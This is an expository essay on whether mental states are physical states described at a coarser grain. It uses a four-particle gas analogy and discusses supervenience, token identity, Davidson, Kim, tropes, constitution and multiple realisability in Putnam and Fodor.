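# Are mental states physical states described at a coarser grain, and does saying so avoid dualism?

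## What does the claim say, and what would make it dualism?

The mind–body problem is the problem of how mental states, such as pains, beliefs and visual experiences, relate to the physical states of brains and bodies. Physicalism, or materialism, holds that everything is physical, including minds. Dualism holds that the mental and the physical are both real and fundamentally different in kind. One popular explanation of how a mind could be physical uses an analogy with heat. The temperature of a gas is an average over the motion of its molecules, and heat is not an extra ingredient alongside them. On this account, a mental state is a physical state of the brain, described with most of the detail left out.

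Philosophers disagree about whether the mind is physical. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey from October and November 2020, which 1,785 of the 7,685 invited philosophers (23%) completed. On the nature of consciousness, according to the October 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003), 51% accepted or leaned towards materialism, 22% dualism and 8% panpsychism, the view that the things physics describes are fundamentally mental, in part or whole. The materialists also disagree with each other. Their 51% corresponds to 33.0% for functionalism (a mental state is whatever state does a certain job), 13.3% for the identity theory (it is a particular kind of brain state) and 4.5% for eliminativism (consciousness, as people ordinarily conceive of it, does not exist), with some double counting because respondents could pick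 more than one answer. On a separate question about the mind in general, 51.9% favoured physicalism and 32.1% non-physicalism. In a newer survey of laypeople, *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025), participants generally attributed physical properties to digestion, but their judgements about consciousness were mixed.

### Four particles and a temperature

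A microstate is the complete physical state of a system at a time, in full detail. For a real gas that means the position and velocity of every molecule, but a list of energies will do for an example. Suppose one gas has four particles with energies 1, 2, 3 and 6, and another has four particles with energies 3, 3, 3 and 3. Both lists add up to 12, so both have a mean of 3. The temperature of a simple gas is proportional to the mean kinetic energy of its particles, so the two gases have the same temperature. (Four particles are really too few for temperature to be a useful notion. The arithmetic works the same way for a roomful.)

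A microstate can be written as x = (e₁, e₂, e₃, e₄), and its mean energy is T(x) = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄)/4. T is a many-to-one map, because each microstate has exactly one mean but many microstates share it. If energies are whole numbers, including zero, 455 microstates have a mean of 3. They form a macrostate, a group of microstates that a coarser description does not distinguish. Coarse-graining means grouping microstates in this way and describing the system only by the group its microstate falls in. The grain of a description is how much physical detail it keeps. A description between these two grains could list the four energies without recording which particle has which. It would distinguish 1, 2, 3, 6 from 3, 3, 3, 3, but not from 6, 3, 2, 1.

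Anyone who knows the four energies can calculate the mean, but the energies can't be recovered from the mean alone. Once the particles have their energies, it follows arithmetically that the mean is 3, and nothing more has to be added for the gas to have a temperature.

Suppose a lamp next to the box is wired to a thermometer so that it glows red whenever the mean energy is 3. The map from the gas's microstates to the lamp's colour is also many-to-one, and it is just as dependable while the wiring holds. But the glow is a separate event, not the gas described at a coarser grain. It matches the state of the gas because of the wiring and the laws of electricity, and would stop matching if the wire were cut. So a many-to-one map from brain states to mental states could hold because mental states are brain states described at a coarser grain, or because laws connect two separate kinds of state.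 Physicalists who point to the map have not yet shown that the mind is more like the temperature than like the lamp.

### Three readings of the claim

The claim about minds has the same form. Let b be the microstate of a person's brain and m(b) the person's mental state. The claim is that m is many-to-one, and that to be in pain is to be in any one of a very large group of brain microstates. The realiser of a pain is the physical state that makes it true, on a given occasion, that the pain is present, much as the energies 1, 2, 3 and 6 make it true that the first gas has a mean of 3. A large difference is that physicists have a formula for the mean, whereas nobody can write m down, and people who make the claim are only convinced that such a function exists.

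"Pain is a coarse-grained brain state" can then mean any of three things.

On what might be called the words-only reading, only our language is coarse. The word "pain" is a rough, convenient way of talking about the detailed workings of the brain. A speaker with enough patience and a large enough vocabulary could do without the word and leave out no fact about the world.

On the real-property reading, the gas has a mean energy of 3 whether or not anybody calculates it. That mean is less specific than the individual energies 1, 2, 3 and 6, but it is a fact about the same four particles. Likewise, "pain" would pick out a property of the brain that is less detailed than its microstate and that many different microstates share.

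On the companion reading, the mental state is distinct from the brain state but present whenever the brain is in one of the right microstates. In the same way, the red glow is distinct from the gas but present whenever the gas has the right mean.

All three are compatible with the many-to-one map, and it is easy to defend one while an opponent attacks another. Van Gulick (2001), in *Reduction, Emergence and Other Recent Options on the Mind/Body Problem*, blames much of the confusion in this debate on a failure to separate two kinds of reduction. One kind relates items in the world, such as objects, events and properties. The other relates items that represent the world, such as concepts, theories and models. List (2023), in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, builds a general framework around a similar contrast, so as to ask when a level of explanation corresponds to a level of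 what exists. The words-only reading is a thesis about representations. The other two are theses about what is there, and they disagree about it. (Some dualists would add that even the words-only reading is less innocent than it looks, because coarse words need minds to draw the groupings.)

### Types, tokens and supervenience

Distinguishing types from tokens makes the readings more exact. A type is a kind, such as pain, and a token is a single occurrence, such as this pain now. The list 3, 3, 3, 3 contains one type of numeral and four tokens of it. Token identity is the claim that each mental event is identical to some physical event. Type identity is the claim that each mental type is identical to some physical type.

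The gas example shows how token identity can hold without type identity. This gas's having its temperature now may be nothing other than its having the energies 1, 2, 3 and 6 now. But the type "has a mean of 3" cannot be the type "has energies 1, 2, 3 and 6", because the gas with four threes belongs only to the first. Multiple realisability is the parallel claim about minds, that one mental type can occur in systems of different physical types. Temperature can still be type-identical to something physical at a higher level, because mean kinetic energy is itself a physical quantity. The analogy presupposes that some physical quantity stands to pain as mean energy stands to temperature, which is an open question.

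The other notion is supervenience, a dependence in which there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. Donald Davidson brought the term into the philosophy of mind in 1970. David Lewis's illustration, which Daniel Stoljar uses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001), is a dot-matrix picture. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and gaps, and two pictures can't differ in symmetry without differing in their dots. Any map like m guarantees supervenience, because a function has only one value for each input, so two people whose mental states differ must also have different microstates. A physical difference need not bring a mental difference, however. Brian McLaughlin and Karen Bennett point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) that a washing machine and a paper bag are physically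 very different but mentally alike, since neither has a mind.

McLaughlin and Bennett give another example, in which a forger copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same shapes and colours as the original, but it will not fetch the same price, because the price depends partly on who painted it. Some mental states may also depend on more than what they are made of. Externalists about mental content hold that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, and 58% of the philosophers who answered that question in Bourget and Chalmers's survey accepted or leaned towards externalism. If externalists are right, the microstate b has to include more than the brain, which makes it harder to specify but doesn't make anything less physical.

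### Reductive and non-reductive physicalism

Physicalists disagree about how closely mental types must line up with physical ones. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel gave the classic account of a close fit in 1961. In his account, one theory reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other theory's laws together with "bridge laws", which connect the two vocabularies. An example of a bridge law is "A gas has such-and-such a temperature if and only if its molecules have such-and-such a mean kinetic energy". Reductive physicalists expect a similar reduction for the mind, or go further and identify mental types with physical types. Non-reductive physicalists hold that everything is physical but that mental types are not identical to the types of physical science.

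According to Van Gulick, defenders of the non-reductive position typically deny that psychological concepts and theories reduce to physical ones, but assert a link between mental and physical things in the world that is strong enough to make the mind physical anyway. Critics on both sides think these two claims are incompatible. David Chalmers, a dualist, and Jaegwon Kim, writing as a reductive physicalist, agree that the mind is physical only if it reduces, but disagree about whether it does.

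Non-reductive physicalists can use the comparison with temperature to show that a coarse state need not be an extra ingredient. But temperature is also the textbook example of a successful reduction, including a bridge law, so the comparison, taken literally, supports the reductive view. A non-reductive physicalist needs an example in which everything is physical but there is no bridge law.

### Three kinds of dualism

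Howard Robinson contrasts "water" with "hurricane" in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism*. Something is water if and only if it is H₂O, so a speaker could replace "water" with "H₂O" and plausibly convey all the same information. No description in physics or chemistry can replace "hurricane" in this way, because hurricanes do not all have the same constitution, and what makes something a hurricane is more what it does than what it is made of. Still, each individual hurricane is, in Robinson's words, "nothing but a collection of physical atoms behaving in a certain way". The special sciences, meaning every science other than fundamental physics, are full of terms like "hurricane". Robinson mentions infectious diseases, devaluations of a currency and coups d'état.

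Robinson uses the hurricane to illustrate predicate dualism, the view that a full description of the world needs mental words that cannot be translated into physical ones. Despite the name, a physicalist can easily accept this view. If "pain" is like "hurricane", every particular pain can be an event in a nervous system even though no neuroscientific term will ever replace the word "pain".

Property dualism is the view that some physical things have mental properties that are themselves not physical. According to Robinson, a view becomes property dualism when it holds that the physical ingredients are not enough even for a single case. A particular hurricane requires only atoms with their normal properties, following the normal laws. A property dualist thinks that a similar list for a brain would leave something out, usually the phenomenal properties of experience, meaning what an experience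 is like for the one who has it, such as how pain feels. Until the early twentieth century many people thought the same of life, and held that organisms needed an irreducible "vital force", but hardly anyone does now. Opinion on consciousness has moved in both directions. Frank Jackson wrote one of the classic defences of property dualism in 1982 but later gave it up for materialism, while Kim published another in 2005.

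Substance dualism is the view that minds are a different kind of thing from physical things. René Descartes, its best-known defender, took a substance to be something that can exist by itself, so he held that a mind could in principle exist without a body. Causal closure is an obstacle to this view. It is the claim that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, which seems to leave no physical events for a separate mind to cause. David Papineau has argued that materialism rose in the 1950s and 1960s because of clear evidence for closure, even inside living bodies.

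The coarse-graining claim is not substance dualism, since on every reading it concerns the states of a brain and posits no second object. On the words-only reading, it is at most predicate dualism. On the companion reading, it is property dualism, even if its defenders call it something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, "property dualism" has two current senses, one of which is a form of non-reductive materialism. A critic who applies the term in that sense has not yet raised an objection.

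The real-property reading is harder to classify as physicalist or dualist. McLaughlin and Bennett describe a standoff over it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Non-reductive physicalists tend to argue that mental properties come automatically with physical ones and are therefore nothing over and above them. Their opponents reply that if the properties are distinct, there are two of them, and the mental one is surely something over and above the physical one.

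A physicalist could argue that coarse-grained properties are physical by construction. A macrostate is a long disjunction of microstates, meaning that the system is in this one, or that one, and so on. If every disjunction of physical properties is itself a physical property, then so is every macrostate, and the real-property reading becomes a version of type identity. Stoljar notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that assumptions of this sort decide whether supervenience entails type identity, and that they are hard to assess. Constructing a disjunction also doesn't show that a given property is identical to it. The disjunction of all the gas microstates in which the lamp glows red is a physical property of the gas, but the lamp's glow is not that property. A physicalist therefore still has to show that pain is identical to the disjunction of its microstates.

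### Identity or an extra law

The temperature and lamp cases differ in why the map holds. Supervenience alone doesn't establish the reason, as McLaughlin and Bennett show with the Wiedemann–Franz law. Under this law, a metal's electrical conductivity varies with its thermal conductivity, so no two metals can differ in one without differing in the other. The two conductivities are still different properties, connected by a law of nature. Things also can't differ in being water without differing in being H₂O, but that is because being water and being H₂O are the same property, not because a law connects them.

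Whether a version of the coarse-graining claim is physicalist or dualist therefore depends on why the map from physical to mental holds. The claim is physicalist if the map holds because of what the mental state is, and dualist if the map requires an extra law of nature that the laws of physics do not include, however reliable that law may be. Saul Kripke illustrated the difference with a story about creation. Once God has settled the energies of the particles in a gas, he has nothing left to do to give it a temperature. If dualism is true, a God who has settled every physical fact about brains still has to decide which of them go with pain. Herbert Feigl called such mind–brain laws "nomological danglers" because they would hang off the laws of physics as brute additions.

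Even exact correlations between brain and mind cannot settle the question on their own, because both sides expect them. Nearly everyone, including a follower of Descartes, accepts that under our laws of nature there is no mental difference without a physical one. The two sides disagree about whether the laws could have been different while the physical facts stayed the same, so that a physical duplicate of a conscious person had no experience.

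A physicalist can avoid dualism without identifying pain with a type of brain state. Suppose that being in pain is being in some state that injury typically causes and that typically causes wincing and avoidance. Then pain requires only a brain state with those causes and effects, and the only laws involved are the physical laws that govern them. The map from physical to mental states holds because of what pain is, even if the states that play this role differ between species. Philosophers call this relation realisation, and non-reductive physicalists rely on it more than on any other. The account works to the extent that pain's causal role captures what pain is, and it is easier to believe that the role captures how pain affects behaviour than how it feels.

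Necessitation dualism seems to fit neither answer. Necessitation dualists hold that mental properties are distinct from physical ones but follow from them in every possible world. Physical duplicates are therefore always mental duplicates, and no contingent law of nature is involved. Some philosophers reject the position as incoherent, citing David Hume's principle that there are no necessary connections between distinct things, but that principle is disputed. The position does at least show why the question has to concern the reason for the map from physical to mental states. On this view, the link between brain and mind is as necessary as the link between four energies and their mean, but the view is still dualist because nothing in what a pain is explains the link.

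## If each mental event is a physical event, is dualism avoided?

Suppose Ann has a headache at noon. A physicalist who doubts that all headaches belong to one type of brain state can still hold that this headache is an event in Ann's brain. Many physicalists have settled for this weaker view, called token identity. Whether it avoids dualism depends on what an event is and on whether a physical event could have nonphysical properties.

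### Davidson's argument

Early identity theorists, and many of their critics, assumed that token identity needed support from correlations between types. They thought that unless headaches always occurred with a particular kind of brain process, there would be no reason to identify any headache with any brain process. In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson argued for token identity from the opposite premise, that no strict laws connect the mental with the physical.

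He began with three principles that seem inconsistent. The first is that at least some mental events cause physical events or are caused by them. Whoever sank the *Bismarck*, for example, moved their body because of what they had perceived, calculated and decided. The second is that whenever one event causes another, the two are covered by a strict law, one that needs no exception clauses. The third is that there are no strict laws for predicting or explaining mental events.

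Davidson reconciled them by separating events from descriptions of events. If one event causes another, it does so however we describe them, but a law applies to events only under certain descriptions. Suppose a bomb destroys a bridge and the explosion is the day's most newsworthy event. Then the day's most newsworthy event caused the collapse, although newsworthiness appears in no law of nature.

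1. The headache caused Ann's arm to move.
2. So a strict law covers the two events, under some pair of descriptions.
3. "Headache" is not one of those descriptions, because no strict law contains mental terms.
4. So the headache has another description, which does fit a strict law. Only physics promises a complete system of such laws, so this description is physical.
5. An event with a physical description is a physical event.

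Davidson called the position anomalous monism. It is "monism" because every event is physical, and "anomalous" because no strict law covers events described in mental terms. The argument doesn't identify which brain event the headache is. It also doesn't cover mental events with no physical causes or effects, if there are any.

Davidson argues for the third principle from how people ascribe beliefs and desires to each other. Answering "Yes" to the question "Is there life on Mars?" shows that a speaker believes there is only if the speaker understands English and means the sound as a reply. A behaviourist who defines the belief by that answer must therefore add these conditions, and each addition brings back a mental term. An interpreter can make sense of one belief only by fitting it to the person's other beliefs, desires and intentions, which requires treating the person as largely rational.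 Physics has no corresponding constraint. Rough generalisations about mind and brain can be useful and well supported, but in Davidson's view nobody could sharpen them into strict laws without changing the vocabulary.

This reasoning does not fit headaches easily, because they are neither rational nor irrational. Davidson's test for a mental event includes them only because it includes every event. An event passes if it has a description that essentially uses a verb such as "notice" or "believe", and even a collision of distant stars can be described as the one that happened while Jones noticed a pencil rolling. Davidson accepted this result because counting more events as mental could only strengthen the claim that all mental events are physical. But the test gives no reason to think that headaches escape strict laws. Steven Yalowitz, in the 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of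 Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, therefore holds that the argument does not cover pains. If there were a strict law about headaches and arm movements, it could apply to Ann's case under the description "headache", and step 4 would not follow.

In 1966, David Lewis had already given an argument that does cover headaches. He defined each experience by its typical causes and effects, added the premise that physics can explain any physical effect that has an explanation, and concluded that types of experience are types of physical state. In the *Supplement to Anomalous Monism*, Yalowitz objects that each premise already rules out Descartes's dualism, so a Cartesian has no reason to accept either.

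Davidson's step 4 is open to a similar complaint. A strict law need not be a law of physics unless the physical world is causally closed, and a dualist who thinks that minds move bodies denies closure. In *The Reductio of Reductive and Non-reductive Materialism*, the dualist Uwe Meixner says that seven arguments for the claim that mental events are physical all beg the question, because each has a premise that only materialists need to accept. Davidson's argument from laws doesn't quite match any of the seven, but the charge has some force against step 4.

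Davidson also weakened the conclusion over time. In 1970 he held that physical terms could single out each mental event uniquely. By 1999 he thought that strict laws would describe regions of space much larger than a person, and he claimed only that "some physical description applies to each mental event". Yalowitz remarks that this claim may be so weak that saying a thought about arithmetic occurs in the Milky Way would count as materialism. Any dualist who gives minds a location could accept that statement.

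Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, defended a more modest thesis, "token physicalism", that "all the events that the sciences talk about are physical events". He did not derive it from premises about causation, and it doesn't include Davidson's denial of psychophysical laws, so someone could accept it and still expect neuroscientists to find an exact law for every mental type. Fodor did not expect this, because he thought physically different systems could share a psychology, but he presented the question as empirical. He stressed that token physicalism is weaker than the claim that every property in the sciences is a physical property, because the identity of two events "presumably" does not guarantee that the properties involved are the same.

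### What kind of thing is a headache at noon?

Jaegwon Kim would reject that "presumably". On his theory, an event is an object's having a property at a time, which he writes as [x, P, t]. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory's two basic principles are that [x, P, t] exists if and only if x has P at t, and that [x, P, t] is the same event as [y, Q, t′] if and only if x = y, P = Q and t = t′.

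Ann's headache is then [Ann, having a headache, noon], and the brain event is [Ann, being in brain state B, noon]. The person and the time are the same, so the two events are identical if and only if having a headache is the same property as being in state B. If it is, everyone with a headache is in state B. Identifying even this one headache with this one brain event therefore commits us to type identity, so token identity is not a weaker alternative.

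For Davidson, by contrast, the headache is a dated particular, like the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79. "Ann's headache at noon" and "the neural event in Ann's brain at noon" can refer to one event even though they involve different properties, just as "the eruption of Vesuvius" and "the cause of the destruction of Pompeii" refer to one eruption. Davidson at first held that events are identical if they have all the same causes and effects, and from 1985 that they are identical if they occupy the same region of space and time. Under the later rule, a metal ball that spins and warms up over the same minute undergoes one event, whereas Kim counts two because spinning and warming are different properties.

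Both ways of counting events have odd results. In *What Events Are*, Jonathan Bennett objects that if a sparrow fell, fell irregularly and fell right to the ground, Kim must say that it suffered several falls at once, some irregular and some not. Likewise, if Ann's headache at noon is severe and throbbing, Kim must say that she has at least three headaches then. Under Davidson's later rule, any property dualist who thinks that headaches occur in the same part of the brain as the neural events that go with them must agree that they are the same events.

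Bennett's *Précis of Events and their Names* takes a middle position. It agrees with Kim that an event is an instance of a property, but denies that his way of counting events follows from this. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The "Supervenience Argument"*, also treat it as a platitude that the event of x's having P exists when x has P, and object only to the assumption that different properties always make different events. They argue that this assumption could be enough on its own to refute non-reductive physicalism, so Kim would beg the question by using it in an argument against that view.

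On Kim's theory, two events can be distinct even though both are physical, as the four-particle gas from the first section shows. Having a mean energy of 3 is a different property from having the energies 1, 2, 3 and 6, so by Kim's rule the gas's having that mean at noon and its having those energies at noon are two events. Nobody would conclude that the mean is non-physical. Similarly, a physicalist who adopts Kim's theory can admit that the headache is not identical to any microscopically specified brain event without conceding anything to dualism. The physicalist does have to explain how the less specific event depends on the more specific one.

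### One event with two kinds of property

Token identity does not exclude dualism if events are as coarse as Davidson takes them to be, just as its failure does not support dualism if they are as fine as Kim takes them to be. Suppose property dualism is true of Ann. At noon an event occurs in her brain, and a complete physics would describe its location, chemistry, causes and effects. By an extra law of nature, events of this sort also hurt, and their hurting is not a physical property. There is only one event here, and it is physical by Davidson's standard because it has a physical description, so token identity and property dualism are both true.

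Andrew Melnyk (2008), in *Can Physicalism Be Non-Reductive?*, credits this objection to Kim and makes it half of a dilemma. On Davidson's theory of events, token identity leaves open how an event's mental property is related to its physical one, so it isn't enough for physicalism. If events are instead instances of properties, Melnyk doubts that an instance of a mental property can intelligibly be an instance of a distinct physical property. The only way he can see is to treat the mental property as a causal role that a physical property fills, but that account is realisation, not token identity.

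Davidson added that the mental supervenes on the physical, but he later specified that he meant weak supervenience. Yalowitz explains that weak supervenience holds within the actual world but allows that, under other laws of nature, the same physical properties might have gone with different mental properties or with none. Property dualists accept this kind of dependence.

A better defence of Davidson is that he talked mostly about predicates. He wrote that "events are mental only as described", and if mental descriptions don't pick out mental properties, the objector can't point to a non-physical property. On this interpretation, anomalous monism is a form of predicate dualism, which physicalists can accept. But something must make it true that "headache" applies to what happened in Ann at noon and not to her sneeze five minutes later.

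Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker, in *A Dilemma for Davidson's Anomalous Monism*, press this point with a comparison to statistical mechanics, the theory that explains heat by the motion of particles. They suggest that Davidson's events are like microstates and his kinds of event are like macrostates. Physicists group microstates into a macrostate because they share a physical feature or affect a measuring device in the same way. If the events we call headaches are also grouped by a feature they already have, Hemmo and Shenker suspect that the feature will turn out to be physical, since Davidson's basic events have only positions in space and time and causal relations. That would bring back type identity. If the grouping comes from outside the events, they think Davidson needs something extra to do the grouping, which they regard as dualism.

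They also argue that mental lawlessness is compatible with type identity. Suppose a system has six microstates and follows a strict law under which 1 turns into 4, 4 into 2, 2 into 1, 3 into 5, 5 into 6 and 6 into 3. The system is in state A when its microstate is 1, 2 or 3, and in state B otherwise. From A, it stays in A if its microstate was 2 and moves to B if it was 1 or 3. No strict law therefore says what follows A, even though A is just a group of microstates. This is a weaker kind of lawlessness than Davidson wanted, because someone who knew the microstate and the grouping could still predict whether A or B comes next. But it does show that the lack of strict psychological laws is not evidence that mental properties are something other than coarse physical ones.

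### Tropes

A physicalist who wants to exclude non-physical properties could try to apply token identity to property instances, or tropes. The redness of this tomato is one trope, and the exactly similar redness of the tomato beside it is another. On this proposal, the painfulness of Ann's headache at noon is identical to some physical trope in her brain. If so, the headache has no non-physical feature of the kind property dualists posit.

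Schneider (2011) argues in *Non-Reductive Physicalism Cannot Appeal to Token Identity* that this works only with tropes. Many philosophers think of properties as universals, which are repeatable, so one and the same redness is present in both tomatoes. Instances of a universal share its nature. Schneider reasons that if being in pain and being in state B are different universals with different natures, an instance of one cannot also be an instance of the other.

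The argument is less secure if a property's nature consists of causal powers, only some of which are essential to it. Then a single instance might have all the powers essential to pain and all those essential to state B. Schneider replies that it would be bizarre for some power to be both essential and inessential to the same instance. But a power can, without contradiction, be essential to something's being a case of B and inessential to its being a case of pain.

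Tropes remove the difficulty about shared natures, because a type is just a set of similar tropes. "Pain" would name a large, physically varied set whose members play a similar causal role. Schneider concludes that this makes the view reductive, since everything in it is a physical trope and the mental types are only ways of sorting them. Non-reductive physicalists would then have to give up their position, but someone who only wants to avoid dualism can welcome the result. The trope view also changes what "coarse-grained" means, because only the set is coarse, while an individual headache is as detailed as any other event in the brain.

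However, trope theory does not show that the proposal is true. Even if sound, Davidson's argument establishes only that the event that hurts is physical, not that its hurting is physical. A property dualist will say that Ann's brain event has two tropes, one physical and one not, and the physicalist needs a further argument to show that these are a single trope.

### The statue and the clay

Other physicalists replace token identity with constitution. Suppose a sculptor shapes a lump of clay into a statue on Tuesday. The lump existed on Monday, but the statue didn't. If somebody squashes the statue, the lump will survive and the statue won't. Many philosophers conclude that the statue and the lump are two things, although the statue contains nothing except clay. Similarly, a brain event might constitute Ann's headache without being identical to it. If one more neuron had fired at noon, Ann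 might have had the same headache but a slightly different brain event. Constitution would also help physicalists respond to arguments, like Saul Kripke's, that start from the possibility of a pain without the brain event that actually accompanies it.

Justin Tiehen's *How Counterpart Theory Saves Nonreductive Physicalism* lists Derk Pereboom, Hilary Kornblith and Sydney Shoemaker among those who have discussed constitution in this connection. Tiehen is more interested in the rival view, held by David Lewis and Allan Gibbard among others, that constitution is identity. On that view, a statue and the lump it is made of are one object. What that object could survive depends on which possible objects we count as its counterparts, which are objects with a similar shape when we call it a "statue" and objects with similar matter when we call it a "lump". A physicalist could say the same about "headache"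 and "brain event", and keep token identity.

Both accounts of the statue are compatible with physicalism, because once the clay has its shape and history, no further law is needed for there to be a statue. Whether the same is true of the headache is disputed. A property dualist can say that neural activity constitutes the headache and add that the headache has a non-physical feel, because constitution, like Davidson's identity, relates particulars without settling whether all their properties are physical. Melnyk concludes that Pereboom's version of the constitution view fares no better than earlier attempts to be both physicalist and non-reductive.

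### Tokens in biology

In *Token physicalism and functional individuation*, James DiFrisco argues that token identity fails even in biology. Biologists often single out processes by what they do. A heartbeat, for example, is one cycle of pumping, so its beginning and end depend on the pumping. Token physicalists need a way to pick out the same process in physical terms, without mentioning its function, and DiFrisco doubts that they have one.

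Part of DiFrisco's case relies on sortalism, the view that a thing's kind determines what counts as the same thing. If heartbeats and physical processes belong to kinds with different conditions for sameness, then no heartbeat is a physical process. This argument should not worry a physicalist much. Goldwater (2018), in *Physicalism and the sortalist conception of objects*, argues that sortalism is incompatible with physicalism, because the facts about kinds that sortalists need are neither fundamental physical facts nor fixed by them. If that is right, a physicalist should reject sortalism anyway, and a sortalist has as much reason to reject physicalism about statues as about hearts.

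DiFrisco's other objection doesn't depend on sortalism. While a heart beats, its cells also repair membranes and burn fat. A full physical description of the region includes all of this, but most of it isn't part of the heartbeat, and the heartbeat's function determines which processes are. The same is true of Ann's brain at noon, which is also keeping her upright and regulating her digestion. In the 1980s, critics of Davidson made the related point that it seems arbitrary to match a piece of reasoning with neural events at one precise place and time. Davidson could answer that the argument from laws proves there is a match, even if nobody can find it. That is a fair answer if the exact boundaries are merely unknown, but a poor one if nothing determines which of a thousand slightly different neural events is the headache.

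But unclear boundaries are common among physical things. No fact of physics settles which molecules at the edge belong to a hurricane, and meteorologists draw the line by what the storm does, but hurricanes are still made entirely of air and water. Functional criteria can also leave boundaries unclear. In a later paper, *Kinds of Biological Individuals*, DiFrisco (2019) finds that individuals defined by their role in evolution are hard to tell apart, and that structural properties help. The objection gives physicalists a reason to stop claiming exact identity, but no reason to believe in anything non-physical. DiFrisco suggests replacing token identity with token composition, in which physical parts make up each heartbeat but no physically defined event is identical to it. Physicalists could accept this for headaches without giving up much, but they would still have to show that the painfulness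 is physical too.

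## Is the same mental state found in physically different systems?

Ann's headache is one event in one brain, but the case against identifying types of mental state with types of brain state comes mostly from comparing very different brains. An octopus, for example, has no cerebral cortex, and most of its neurons are in its arms. If an octopus can be in pain in the same sense as Ann, it is hard to think of one type of brain state that could be pain in both.

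### Putnam's octopus

Hilary Putnam published this argument in 1967, in a paper he later retitled *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975). He grants that "pain is a brain state" makes sense. People can know that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules, even though temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy. So knowing about their pains without knowing about their brains doesn't show that pain isn't a brain state. Putnam treats the identity theory as an empirical hypothesis, which he considers very unlikely.

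Supporters of the identity theory would have to find a physical-chemical state that occurs in every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or mollusc, and that could not occur in any creature incapable of pain. That state would also have to occur in any life on other planets that feels pain. Because identity theorists meant their theory to cover every psychological state, one exception would refute it. For example, if hungry people and hungry octopuses are in different physical-chemical states, then hunger is not a brain state, even if pain is.

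According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Distinct physical kinds can realise some mental kinds.
2. If distinct physical kinds can realise a mental kind, that mental kind is not identical to any one of them.
3. So some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The argument is valid, so an identity theorist has to reject or reinterpret a premise. Putnam gave surprisingly little biological evidence for the first premise, and he mentioned a fact that counts against it. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, but he thought their structures were virtually identical. Parallel evolution might likewise have led to a single physical state of pain everywhere, though Putnam thought this was too much to hope for.

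Putnam's positive reason came from how we judge that an animal is hungry or thirsty. We call an animal thirsty only if it tends to look for something to drink and stops when it has had enough. Similar behaviour is some evidence that two animals have a similar functional organisation, meaning that their internal states lead to one another and to behaviour in similar ways. It is much weaker evidence that the states are physically alike. Putnam described functional organisation with a table of probabilities. One line might read: "In state 1, on smelling food, approach it and enter state 2, with probability 0.9." Any system whose states follow the table has that organisation, whatever it is made of. His proposal that pain is a functional state in this sense was an early version of functionalism.

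This makes it rather easy for different animals to share a mental state. If we identify thirst by roughly similar behavior, we will find it in animals with very different bodies. Putnam admitted this, calling the similarity "an artifact of the way in which we identify these states". Later critics emphasized this point.

### Possible cases and actual cases

A mental state is multiply realisable if physically different systems could have it, and multiply realised if such systems actually do. Polger (2024) gives memory as an example in *Multiple Realizability*. People remember using the hippocampus, while bees use structures called mushroom bodies. If people and bees share a kind of memory, two different structures actually realise it. A silicon implant that stored memories would be another case, but so far it is only a possible one.

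A possible counterexample is enough to refute an identity claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* compares being in pain with having a mass of one kilogram. If having a mass of one kilogram is the same thing as having a mass of 2.2 pounds, nothing could have the first without the second. Likewise, if pain is the firing of C-fibres (nerve fibres that philosophers use as a stand-in for whatever the right neural state turns out to be), nothing could be in pain without firing C-fibres. So if a Martian could be in pain without having C-fibres, then pain is not the firing of C-fibres, whether or not Martians exist.

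It is hard to know whether such a Martian is possible. People can imagine water that isn't H₂O, but that doesn't make it possible. An identity theorist can say that a wincing Martian without the right neurons would not be in pain, and describing the Martian as being in pain doesn't answer this. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, who wrote a book on the topic, hold that claims about possibility need evidence too, and that the best evidence would be many actual cases. That seems right, at least for anyone who shares Putnam's view that the question is empirical, and it explains why so much of the later debate is about biology.

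### Money and bridge laws

In *Special Sciences*, Fodor extended Putnam's argument from psychology to every science except physics. Suppose economists have a law that events of kind S₁ bring about events of kind S₂. To reduce it to physics in the classic way, a physicist needs three further laws:

- S₁ ↔ P₁ (a bridge law)
- S₂ ↔ P₂ (another bridge law)
- P₁ → P₂ (a law of physics)

Fodor's example is Gresham's law, which says roughly that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains more silver, people will spend the worse coin and hoard the better one. To reduce Gresham's law to physics, a physicist would need a physical kind that is present in all monetary exchanges and in nothing else. But some exchanges involve strings of wampum (shell beads), others dollar bills, and others signing a cheque. If every exchange is a physical event, a long enough list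 joined by "or" will cover them all: handing over shells, or handing over printed paper, or signing a cheque, and so on. Fodor accepts that this list exists but denies that it picks out a natural kind.

Fodor uses "natural kind" to mean roughly a kind that figures in the laws of some science. Many true descriptions don't pick out natural kinds. For example, many objects have been transported to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but there are no laws about such objects as such. Fodor also argues that joining two laws with "or" doesn't generally make a third. It is a law that sunlight causes green plants to make carbohydrates, and another that friction causes heat, but it isn't a law that sunlight on green plants or friction causes carbohydrate production or heat. A bridge law would also have to cover every possible monetary system, including ones nobody has invented yet. Fodor thought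 that psychology and neurology were probably related in the same way as economics and physics.

His alternative is to let the bridge statements be long disjunctions and stop calling them laws. This also explains why the laws of psychology have exceptions. Suppose hunger is always one of three physical states, P₁, P₂ or P₃, and searching for food is always Q₁ or Q₂. By the laws of physics, P₁ leads to Q₁, P₂ leads to Q₂, and P₃ leads to fainting. Then hungry animals search for food unless their hunger is P₃, and the exception breaks no physical law. If psychologists split hunger into three kinds to avoid the exception, they would lose the generalisation.

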